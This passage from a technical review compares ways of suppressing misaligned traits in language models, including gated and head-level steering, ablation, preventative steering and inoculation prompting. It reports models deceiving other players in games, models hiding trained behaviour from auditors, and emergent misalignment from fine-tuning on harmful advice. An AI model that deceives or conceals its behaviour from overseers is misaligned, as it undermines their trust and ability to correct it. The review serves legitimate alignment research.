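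Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose projections are furthest from the desired behaviour. Their other gate adds a memory. It measures the shortfall e of each token from a chosen level of alignment, keeps a running average ē of recent shortfalls, and steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

cut off at 0 and 1. After each token, the running average becomes (1 − β) times its old value plus β times the new shortfall.

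This example uses invented settings of p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1, κ₂ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, and a token with a shortfall of 2. If the text before the token was exactly on target, the running average is 0.5 and the gate steers the token with a probability of 55%. If the token is the fifth such token in a row, the average is about 1.5 and the probability is 86%. The gate is therefore more likely to leave a token alone when its shortfall is isolated than when it follows a run of similar ones.

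On two models and three target behaviours, including reduced toxicity, these two gates changed behaviour more than other gates with the same budget and preserved fluency best. When the target was reduced toxicity, only these two gates produced answers that judges preferred to the unsteered model's on instruction following at every budget. The memory helped most when the budget was small. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test boundaries learned from a classifier, but a memory might help there too, because many tokens in honest answers fall briefly below the line. A memory would not help with text whose tokens all sit slightly below the line, which seems closer to what happened in Llama.

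A gate can also select individual numbers within an activation vector. *GAPS* (2026) edits a number only if it distinguishes the wanted from the unwanted behaviour in a set of examples and its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour.

### Repetition over long conversations

Small defects can build up over a conversation because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. In the first round, Herbster and colleagues tested Llama on 20 five-turn conversations about facts, in which a scripted user kept asserting falsehoods. By the last turn, all three methods had raised the honesty score to about 70, compared with less than 8 without steering. Coherence stayed above 90 throughout, but under constant steering about 35% of the sentences were reused from earlier in the conversation, more than under either gated method.

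They also ran 20 conversations of ten turns in which another language model played a user in distress. The differences were larger there:

| | Sentences reused by the last turn | Coherence | Compassion, first to last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, unsteered | about 45% | above 85 | 80 to 75 |
| Constant steering | about 85% | 90, falling to 70 | 79 to 75 |
| Target method | about 60% | above 85 | 75 to 75 |
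| Mirror method | about 40% | above 85 | 70 to 55 |

Under constant steering, the model maintained its compassion score but mostly repeated itself. With the mirror method, it repeated itself no more than an unsteered compassionate model, but its compassion score fell 15 points over the ten turns. The target method kept the trait steadiest of the three, with a moderate amount of repetition.

Gating doesn't rule out severe repetition at high steering strengths. Casey and colleagues replayed a recorded 40-turn game with Qwen3.6-27B, let the model write its private notes at length, and measured how many four-token sequences were duplicates within a reply.

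| Condition | Duplicated sequences |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.1% |
| Target method, α = 12 | 0.8% |
| Target method, α = 24 | 0.9% |
| Target method, α = 36 | 9.8% |

At α = 36, one reply repeated four sentences for 976 tokens. The software kept that reply in the conversation history, and the four sentences then reappeared in 14 consecutive turns. Every reply was still in the correct format, so an automatic check for valid output would have passed them all. At the same strength, the target method's MMLU score had moved by only 0.6 points and its judged coherence had stayed near the baseline. In the games that Casey and colleagues used for their main results, a 300-character limit on the notes probably prevented the problem.

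### Honesty in games and audits

In those main results, honesty steering reduced deception in Four Bridges, a game where four players choose between four rooms and only one player knows which room is deadly. The unsteered model deceived the others in 86% of games, by luring them into that room or keeping quiet. The target method reduced this to 35% at α = 12, 4% at α = 24 and zero at α = 36. The steered player's average score also fell, from 1.80 to 1.27. Casey and colleagues think this happened because the player gave away its advantage, though they can't rule out reduced ability.

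Herbster and colleagues face the same ambiguity in Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to the crewmates to win. Steering Llama's impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The team left out constant steering because impostors that play badly would also lose. But the target method had damaged Llama's ordinary answers as much as constant steering had, so its 95% may also reflect bad play. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest.

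The methods differed less on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty rate rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with constant steering and 75.5% with the mirror method. Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

Capability matters less in an audit, where nobody needs the steered answers for anything else. In AuditBench, an AI investigator tries to discover behaviour that a model has been trained to hide. With honesty steering as one of its tools, the investigator succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The team is about 90% confident that the gated methods work very well for this purpose.

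### Steering an emergently misaligned model

Most of these tests used a malicious prompt or a game to make an aligned model misbehave. Herbster and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.3-70B model that someone had fine-tuned on risky financial advice until it was broadly misaligned. They steered it with the honesty vector from the original model.

| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | MASK honesty |
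|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Misaligned fine-tune | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With the target method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With the mirror method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The vector still worked after the fine-tuning and made the model far more honest on MASK than the original model. But it removed at most about half of the misaligned answers. An honesty vector can be expected to correct dishonesty, but a model can give a misaligned answer sincerely, such as recommending a reckless investment. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment much further in smaller models by steering on features they had selected for that purpose.

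The mirror method had the lower misalignment rate here, even though it is the gentler edit and raised honesty less. Its rate is also easier to trust, because the target method had badly damaged the original Llama's ordinary answers, and incoherent text can lower the measured rate by itself.

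## Removing a direction or steering fewer components

Gating limits damage by editing fewer tokens. Researchers can also change less of each token's activations, either by deleting only the part that lies along the trait direction or by steering a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They often use deletion, or ablation, to test whether a direction causes a trait, but they rarely measure the model's remaining capabilities. More is known about how steering individual heads affects capability and coherence, and in most tests it did less damage than steering the residual stream.

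### Why later layers can undo an ablation

Suppose a token has a projection of 10 onto the trait direction, and ablation at layer 20 sets it to 0. If layers 21 and 22 then add 3 and 4 units along that direction to the residual stream, the projection rises to 7. Later layers can restore the projection because other directions still hold information about the trait, such as what the user asked for and how the answer began.

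Ablating at every layer removes each new contribution as it arrives. A researcher can get the same result by editing the weights once. For a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, and a trait direction v of unit length, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − vvᵀW

If every matrix that writes to the residual stream gets this edit, no layer can put the component back. But editing weights can fail to remove the trait. Nadaf projected his persona directions out of weights that write to the residual stream, then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what he extracted the second time lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. When he pushed activations towards the persona, the edited and unedited models began to favour misaligned answers at the same steering strength. He attributes this to the edit missing the directions in the weights through which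 fine-tuning installs misalignment.

Ablating a direction at more layers removes it more thoroughly but also risks more damage. A direction computed at layer 40 may represent something else at layer 5, and removing it there could delete information unrelated to the trait.

Researchers also have to choose how many directions to remove. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, ablation removes all of them at once:

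h′ = h − VVᵀh

Nadaf describes the reckless persona with four directions for each subject area, such as medicine or code. A subspace of several directions can capture parts of a trait that one direction misses, but it can also include more of what the model needs. His subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's default Assistant character, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565, so removing it might also weaken that character.

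With constant steering, researchers can adjust the strength, and a higher strength suppresses the trait more but does more damage. Ablating a given direction at given layers has no strength setting, so if it does too much damage, the researcher has to try fewer layers or a different direction.

### What a random direction controls for

The usual control for an ablation is to remove a random direction in the same way. If removing the trait direction eliminates the trait but removing a random one doesn't, the effect depends on the direction chosen.

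A random direction is a poorer control for damage in ablation than in constant steering. In constant steering, a random vector of the same length moves the activation just as far as the trait vector does. In ablation, the size of the edit depends on how far the activation already extends along the direction, and it barely extends along a random one. If an activation of length 40 is spread over 5,120 numbers, its projection onto a random direction is typically about 40/√5,120, or 0.56. The charged token in the earlier worked example had a projection of about 11 onto the trait vector, so ablating the trait vector would move it about 20 times as far. A harmless random ablation therefore doesn't show that ablating the trait vector is harmless, or that any damage from doing so is specific to the trait. Nadaf acknowledges that his random subspace matched his persona subspace in number of dimensions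 but not in the share of the activations it carried.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how the control works in an experiment that gave Llama-3.3-70B mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 requests, Llama asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The paper calls this a "derail", though the text itself is fine. The paper derived the direction from half of the requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

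| Requests that led to a clarifying question | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second test half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 answers in the first half and 44 in the second, so the edit affected the output. The edit may still have been small, because the model always output its most likely next word, and one changed word early on can alter everything after it.

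The result shows that ablation can remove a particular habit, but the habit here was asking for clarification, which isn't a misaligned trait and is often the better response. The experiment did not measure coherence or capability under ablation. The paper describes the answers as fluent at the strongest settings of a separate test, but that test used constant steering rather than ablation.

### Capability after removing a refusal direction

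One of the few capability figures for ablation comes from a study of refusal. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) edited the weights of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters so that the models could no longer write along a refusal direction. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original in every model. It also stayed within that margin when they removed random directions.

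This shows that a model can lose a direction at every layer and still do well on MMLU. But refusal is not a misaligned trait. Safety training adds it on purpose, and a model has little use for it when answering questions about chemistry or law. A direction for sycophancy or making things up could well overlap more with the skills that MMLU tests. MMLU is also a weak test of writing.

### Ablation in emergently misaligned models

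Few figures show how much capability or coherence emergently misaligned models lose under ablation. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report the most informative ones in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, computed the difference of means between the model's misaligned and aligned answers, and removed that direction as the model ran. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did much the same with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, also trained on bad medical advice. Nadaf removed his persona subspace from a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model while it generated answers.

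| Study | What was removed | Misaligned answers | With a random control | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Model's own direction, one band of layers | 21.4% → 9.8% | about 22% | Matched to the control |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Model's own direction, all layers | 21.4% → 3.1% | about 22% | Reduced |
| Li and colleagues | Model's own direction | 4.48% → 1.30% | Not reported | Not reported separately |
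| Nadaf | Persona subspace | Down by 36% | Up by 1.6% | Not reported |

These experiments measured misalignment and sometimes coherence. The ablated models have no reported scores for knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, so it is unclear whether ablation leaves their capabilities intact.

Drake and Eberstadt more than halved misalignment by removing the direction from one band of layers, with no loss of coherence relative to the control. Removing it everywhere eliminated most of the remaining misalignment but made the text less coherent. Broken text may account for part of that further improvement, because their misalignment rate is a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

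The same researchers also built a persona vector in the usual way, by contrasting system prompts in the original model. Adding this vector made models misaligned, so it represents something relevant. But removing it from the misaligned model at the layers where that worked best left 27.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 10.1% for the model's own direction in the same run. Removing it at every layer destroyed coherence. Removing two vectors for what looks like the same trait can therefore do very different amounts of damage, even with the same formula.

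Removing a badly chosen direction can make misalignment worse. Li and colleagues took the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from the one trained on medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Only coherent answers counted, so broken text can't explain the rise. The two models' own misalignment directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, so there was little reason to expect the swap to help, but the harm is harder to explain. The medical model's activations may already have pointed away from the insecure-code direction. Ablation would then have raised a negative projection to zero, pushing the model towards misalignment. There was no random control, so removing other unrelated directions might also have had a similar effect.

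Nadaf's 36% is an uncertain figure, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. He can't say whether the remaining misalignment reaches the output by other routes or whether the edit was simply too weak. (Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning is a different method with its own costs.)

### Replacing the output of a few attention heads

An edit can also target the parts of the model that produce the trait. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. The simplest way to disable a head is to set its output to zero, but later layers may never normally receive that value. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* avoids this problem by using the same head's output from the original, well-behaved model instead.

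The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on one kind of harmful advice (medical, financial or sports). To find the relevant attention heads, the researchers copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original one and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 in the misalignment direction. They kept the top five of 368 heads for each model, three of which were the same across models. They then ran each misaligned model alongside the original and, at every token, replaced the outputs of its five heads with the original's. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

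| Training data | Misaligned, no edit | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Coherent answers, no edit → chosen heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 109 → 115 of 144 |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 118 → 132 of 144 |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 113 → 132 of 144 |

Coherence rose slightly here, so broken text does not explain the fall in misalignment. Among coherent answers alone, misalignment in the financial model still fell from 62% to 14%. The gain in coherence is plausible because the edit restores part of a healthy model. Vetter and colleagues' steering, by contrast, left the incoherence from fine-tuning in place.

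The capability check was much weaker. It used 30 multiple-choice maths questions, and no misaligned model's score changed by more than one point. But these models scored between 20 and 22 throughout, and the right answer was C for 20 of the questions, so a model that could no longer do any maths and always chose C would have done about as well. The researchers say the check doesn't establish that general capability survived. The misalignment rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

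Using this method as a repair requires running the original model too, and someone who has the original could often just use it instead. The experiment is more useful as evidence that much of the misalignment passes through a few components, which other methods could target with less compute.

### Finding the heads that carry persona

Izawa and colleagues also looked for a small target, but in models that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. They suspected that steering the residual stream harms coherence because the stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. A persona vector computed there would pick up unrelated information, and steering would amplify it. They therefore looked for the place where persona information enters the stream:

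1. Compute a difference of means at the input and output of every attention layer and every MLP.
2. Compare these vectors from layer to layer. In the residual stream, the persona direction shifted gradually at first and then turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B). After that it stayed nearly constant.
3. Add the vector to the output of each attention layer and MLP in turn. Only the attention layers from step 2 had a large effect on the trait, except that hallucination in Qwen responded most at layer 19.
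4. Score each head in that layer by how much it contributes to the persona vector.

If f is the persona vector at the attention layer's output and fᵢ is the part that comes from head i, the head's score is the inner product

sᵢ = ⟨fᵢ, f⟩

The parts add up to f, so the scores add up to the squared length of f, and each score is one head's share of that total. A head that pushes against the persona gets a negative score. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas, including evil and humorous. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads.

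To test whether the model needs such heads, they prompted Qwen to adopt each persona and zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The full test therefore removed more than the three main heads. Trait scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads did not reduce them. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady throughout, and IFEval scores did not drop when only heads in layers 20 and 15 were zeroed.

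This is the best evidence that removing components can suppress a persona with little measured loss of capability or coherence. But the three heads carry humour and enthusiasm as well as malice, so a model without them would presumably also be worse at humour when a user asked for it. Neither MMLU nor a coherence score would detect that.

### Steering only those heads

Steering the heads instead of zeroing them keeps their normal output and makes the strength adjustable again. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer, using the score described earlier, which averages trait control over coherence levels of 80 and above. They tested each place on six personas, both amplifying a trait under a neutral prompt and suppressing a trait the prompt requested. Steering only the Style Modulation Heads scored best in 11 of the 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

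The three exceptions on Llama all involved amplifying a harmful trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). In those cases, steering the residual stream just after attention did best and steering the heads came second. For suppression, which matters more for safety, the heads won for all six personas on Llama. These are the suppression scores for two of them, where higher is better:

| Where Llama-3.1-8B was steered | Humorous | Loser |
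|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Whole attention output | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| Style Modulation Heads only | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Those heads plus heads that oppose the persona | 88.7 | 77.7 |

Steering the residual stream after the MLP, as researchers usually do, gave by far the worst results. For these two personas, steering just after attention instead achieved most of the improvement, without any search for special heads. Izawa and colleagues had thought that also steering the opposing heads might protect coherence by limiting extreme shifts in style, but it made the results worse.

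Steering the heads also generally did the least damage to MMLU scores, IFEval scores and perplexity, both when suppressing any of the traits and when amplifying the three personality traits. When amplifying harmful traits, however, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did, though perplexity was still better. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers are more than a matter of style and depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. This exception matters less to someone who only wants to suppress harmful traits, because it appeared only when amplifying them.

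Izawa and colleagues suppressed only traits that came from a system prompt. They did not test traits that fine-tuning had built into the weights, which may rely on other heads. Larger or differently designed models may also be harder to steer this way. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found similar heads, but spread over several attention layers. Controlling a persona in those models could require editing many more heads, which might lose some of the advantage of editing only a few.

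## Comparing steering at inference with interventions during training

Steering at inference edits every answer a model gives, so any damage lasts as long as the steering stays on. A developer can instead intervene during fine-tuning and deploy the model without steering. The model may then fail to learn something useful or pick up a fault that ordinary tests miss. In the clearest direct comparison, the training-time method did about a quarter as much damage as steering at inference for the same reduction in the trait. But the same method failed badly when the training used rewards instead of example answers.

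### Why steering towards a trait can keep it out of the weights

Preventative steering sounds backwards, because it pushes a model towards the trait the developer wants to avoid. An invented example with one dimension shows why it can work. Suppose harmful training data fit best when the trait is at level 5, and the model starts at 0. Let w be the level that the weights produce and s the level that steering adds:

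loss = (w + s − 5)²

Training changes w until the loss reaches zero, at w = 5 − s. The developer then removes s, leaving only w.

| Steering during training (s) | Trait left in the weights (w) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 |
| −4 | 9 |

At s = 5 the steered model already fits the data, so training leaves the weights unchanged. At s = 8 the steering overshoots, and training compensates by reducing the trait in the weights below its starting level. In the last row, the developer steers away from the trait during training, and the weights end up with more of it than they would have without steering.

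A real model can fit its data in many ways, so it may not behave like this. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this by calculating how a small change in Qwen2.5-7B's activations would affect the loss on evil training answers. Without steering, moving the activations further along the evil vector would lower the loss, so training pushed the model towards evil. With the evil vector added at a coefficient of 1.5, moving them back would lower the loss, so training pushed the model away from evil, as it does at s = 8. Preventative steering also lowered the evil scores of models that had already learned to be evil, which fits this account.

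A random vector of the same length also created a push against itself, but it gave much less protection. The training data had not been pushing the model along that direction, so there was no shift to reverse.

The team then controlled the push directly during one pass through the evil data. Ordinary training produced an evil score of 76 out of 100. Forcing the push away from evil at every layer lowered the score to 9, and forcing it towards evil raised it to 94. These runs support the explanation, but coherence eventually fell to zero during them, so incoherent text may have affected the scores.

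Inoculation prompting seems to work differently. A prompt that asks for evil makes evil answers less surprising, which lowers the loss and leaves the model less to learn. With the prompt, the push along the evil vector during training shrank to about zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still reached an evil score of 78 when the team removed the push along that vector without using a prompt. Inoculation prompting also failed to reduce evil in models that already had the trait, although other researchers have seen it do so.

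A preventative vector can affect more than its intended trait. When Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic data, the evil vector held sycophancy to 57.8, close to the 50.0 achieved with the sycophancy vector. On evil data, the sycophancy vector gave little protection, leaving an evil score of 81.2, compared with 42.6 for the evil vector and 90.8 with no vector. A developer who uses the evil vector may therefore also keep the model from learning other behaviour, some of which could be useful.

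### Matching the trait level instead of the coefficient

A coefficient of 1.25 has different effects at inference and during training, so using the same coefficient would not make the two methods comparable. At inference, it is the size of a shift that the later layers must process in every answer. During training, it sets how much the weights adjust over hundreds of updates, and the shift is removed before anyone uses the model.

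A fair comparison of the damage from each method uses coefficients that bring the trait to the same level. In the experiment described next, those were 2.0 at inference and 1.25 during training. Using 1.25 for both would have left more of the trait under inference-time steering and probably made that method look less damaging.

### Teaching a model 1,000 new facts

*Persona Vectors* makes this comparison for hallucination. Its hypothesis is that training a model on new facts might also teach it to make things up. True facts the model has never seen are much like invented ones to it, since it would not have stated either before training.

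Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, later than Qwen2.5-7B's training data, and turned each fact into 20 question-and-answer conversations. Qwen was fine-tuned on these conversations and then tested on each fact with a newly worded question. To measure hallucination, GPT-4.1-mini scored Qwen's answers to 20 other questions, each asked ten times, from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored about 20.

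Fine-tuning taught the model the facts but raised its hallucination score. Steering the fine-tuned model away from hallucination at inference brought the score back to about 20, and so did repeating the fine-tuning with preventative steering instead. Both methods applied steering at every layer.

| | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | Baseline |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | Not the problem here |
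| Steering at inference, coefficient 2.0 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.25 | 79% | Preserved |

Steering at inference cost 56 percentage points of accuracy on the new facts, and preventative steering cost 14. Put another way, fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 87 points, and the two methods kept 31 and 73 of them. (The model could answer a few questions before training because some later events are easy to guess.)

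The 37% doesn't show whether the model lost the facts or became reluctant to state them. Steering against hallucination discourages statements the model is unsure of, and the model may well represent recently learned facts as uncertain. If so, the facts are still in the weights, and switching off the steering would let the model state them again, though the hallucinations would also return. The 14 points lost under preventative steering can be recovered only by training the model again.

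The gap might also be smaller with a gentler method at inference than steering every layer. Izawa and colleagues did much less damage by steering a few attention heads. Hallucination was also the only trait in their tests that noticeably affected MMLU scores. The fact experiment covers one trait in one 7-billion-parameter model and did not measure coherence.

The same researchers tested whether preventative steering harms a model when the training data are harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers the model had written itself. MMLU scores hardly changed at any coefficient. Sycophancy and hallucination scores, which started above zero, fell to about zero. This suggests that a developer could use the method without knowing whether a dataset is harmful. However, MMLU does not measure whether a model has become too cautious or too disagreeable to be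 helpful.

### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They considered methods for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, so the model should still learn the customer's task.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. The defences were:

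- A KL penalty, which adds λ times the KL divergence to the loss. KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model.
- An activation penalty, which does the same for distances between activations.
- Preventative steering with an evil vector at a coefficient of 5.
- Inoculation prompting.
- Interleaving, which mixes harmless examples into the training data, here at 5% of the dataset's size.

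They also tried choosing the harmless examples instead of drawing them at random. For each candidate answer, they compared its loss under several misaligned models with its loss under the aligned one:

score = (average misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

The small constant ε stops a few very predictable answers from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does, so training on it should counteract misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and the team filtered these out because training on them made models answer general questions incoherently.

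The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers in the subject of its training data, which is the behavior it was trained to produce.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Harmful in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
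| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

After fine-tuning without a defence, 11% to 23% of answers were incoherent, depending on the dataset, compared with 1% before fine-tuning. Preventative steering cut misalignment by an average of 96.6% and removed most of this incoherence.

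Some of that gain probably came from the models learning less from the data. A model that learned nothing would have perfect scores in the first two columns, and preventative steering did make the models learn less of the harmful advice. The effect was much stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model, where harmful answers in the trained subject fell from 64% to 3% for medicine and from 31% to 1% for law. The exception was insecure code, which the steered 7-billion-parameter model wrote about as often as the undefended one (51% against 52%), while its incoherence on general questions fell from 19% to 3%.

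Kaczér and colleagues count it against a defence if the model fails to learn bad medical advice, because a good defence should block only the broad misbehaviour and still let the model learn whatever narrow task the data contain. An evil vector is bound to interfere with a task that is itself harmful, so harmless tasks are a better guide to what an ordinary customer would lose.

In two tests, the model learned new tasks at least as well with preventative steering as without it. One test required it to learn arithmetic with swapped symbols, such as a plus sign that means multiplication. It solved 32% to 39% of the problems with preventative steering and 30% to 38% without. With the KL penalty, which discourages the model from diverging from its original outputs, it solved at most 1%, because the task requires answers that the original model would never give. In the other test, the model learned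 to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Over five runs, preventative steering raised its score from 40.7% to 48.9%. The researchers don't know why, though the steering vector may have prevented overfitting.

Inoculation prompting was much weaker than preventative steering in the smaller model, but it worked well in the larger one, where it cut misalignment after the medical training from 35% to 6% and incoherence from 5% to 2%. Harmful answers about medicine fell only from 64% to 45%, so the model retained far more of the narrow task it was trained on than it did under preventative steering.

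Drake and Eberstadt also found little degradation when they used an inoculation prompt on a Qwen model of the same size. Their prompt presented insecure code as a security exercise that the user had asked for. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. The model also wrote insecure code less often, about 10% of the time instead of 28%.

Randomly chosen harmless data preserved the narrow task but did not improve coherence, and larger amounts reduced coherence. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of this data to 50%, the 7-billion-parameter model gave incoherent answers 18% to 30% of the time, compared with 11% to 16% for the same share of selected data. They consider selected data the best defence overall because it preserved all the tasks they tried.

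### Stronger preventative steering did not mean more incoherence

At inference, a higher coefficient sooner or later ruins the text. Kaczér and colleagues saw no such pattern when they varied the coefficient during training:

| Coefficient | Medical: misaligned | Medical: incoherent | Medical: harmful in subject | Code: misaligned | Code: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
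| 1 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 52.6% | 0.7% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 48.8% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

For medical advice, a coefficient of 1 removed 87% of the misalignment without reducing narrow learning. Most of the reduction in the main results came from raising the coefficient to 5 to remove the last two points of misalignment. A coefficient of 1 would have been enough for someone who only needed misalignment below 3%.

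The code column is much less orderly. At a coefficient of 1, more than half the answers were incoherent, which partly explains the low misalignment rate there. Incoherence then fell, rose and fell again. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of these jumps may be due to chance.

Most of the study's results also come from single runs, including the main results for both model sizes and those for the swapped symbols. The differences between preventative steering and no defence are too large and consistent across datasets to be luck, but small differences, such as 0.8% against 1.0% in the averages, don't establish a ranking. The Faroese figures and the reinforcement-learning results below come from repeated runs.

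### Why preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, the model learned by imitating fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Kaczér and colleagues tested the defences in this setting by training Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. The model made four attempts at each problem, with rewards based on correctness and use of the required format. After training, they removed any steering or prompt and tested the model on 100 new problems.

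| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7% |
| With preventative steering, coefficient 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventative steering, coefficient 5 | 38.3% |
| With a KL penalty | 87.7% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 5% harmless data | 91.3% |

Preventative steering with a coefficient of 1 eliminated the benefit of training. With a coefficient of 5, the model performed much worse than it had before training. These figures are averages over three runs. Results for the two steered conditions varied by about ten points between runs, far less than the amount by which they fell short of training without steering.

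The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the steered model generates its own training data. In imitation learning, the model learns from answers someone else wrote, so a vector that garbles its output does no direct harm. In reinforcement learning, garbled attempts earn no useful reward, so training has no good outputs to reinforce. The damage that steering usually does at inference then affects training and stays in the weights after the vector is removed.

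If that is right, a coefficient below 1 or a better-chosen layer might avoid the problem, but the study tested neither. Inoculation prompting did not have this problem here, presumably because telling a model to be evil does not stop it from doing arithmetic. A developer who trains with rewards would therefore have good reason to prefer inoculation prompting or harmless data to preventative steering.

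### Blocking selected features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, made a second comparison between training-time methods and steering at inference, covering six subjects of harmful training data. Their own method resembles activation capping applied during training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, and then penalised fine-tuning for strengthening them:

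total loss = task loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

z is a feature's activation in the model under training, and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless training raises a feature above its original level. For features that misaligned training weakens, z and z₀ swap places.

At one setting, averaged over the six subjects, this intervention reduced misalignment by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the narrow task fell by 4.14%.

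The researchers then compared their own penalty, at a range of strengths, with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty and steering at inference. For steering at inference, they tried two kinds of steering vector and kept the better one. Their own penalty removed more misalignment than any of the alternatives for the same success at the narrow task.

This comparison covers whole curves instead of single settings, which makes it fairer than most. But the narrow task was again to give bad advice, and an inference-time edit against misalignment would naturally suppress that too, so the curves don't measure how much each method reduces useful ability. The result also favours only one penalty, tested by its designers, and doesn't establish that training-time methods in general beat steering at inference.

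### Keeping a wanted trait while blocking an unwanted one

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) avoids the problem of the harmful narrow task by using training data that contain one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one of its nine setups, the data are dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. A good method should produce a model that answers in French and is not misaligned.

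Their method is another version of preventative steering, with extra weights in place of a vector. It uses LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that developers can attach to a model and train while the model's own weights stay fixed:

1. Train one adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Throw away the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

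The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. In two other variants, learned gates turn the first adapter up or down for each token. One of them also turns the second adapter up whenever the first goes down.

The researchers compared all three versions with inoculation prompting, preventative steering at a coefficient of 5, a KL penalty, and concept ablation fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during training but not at deployment. The nine setups covered models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

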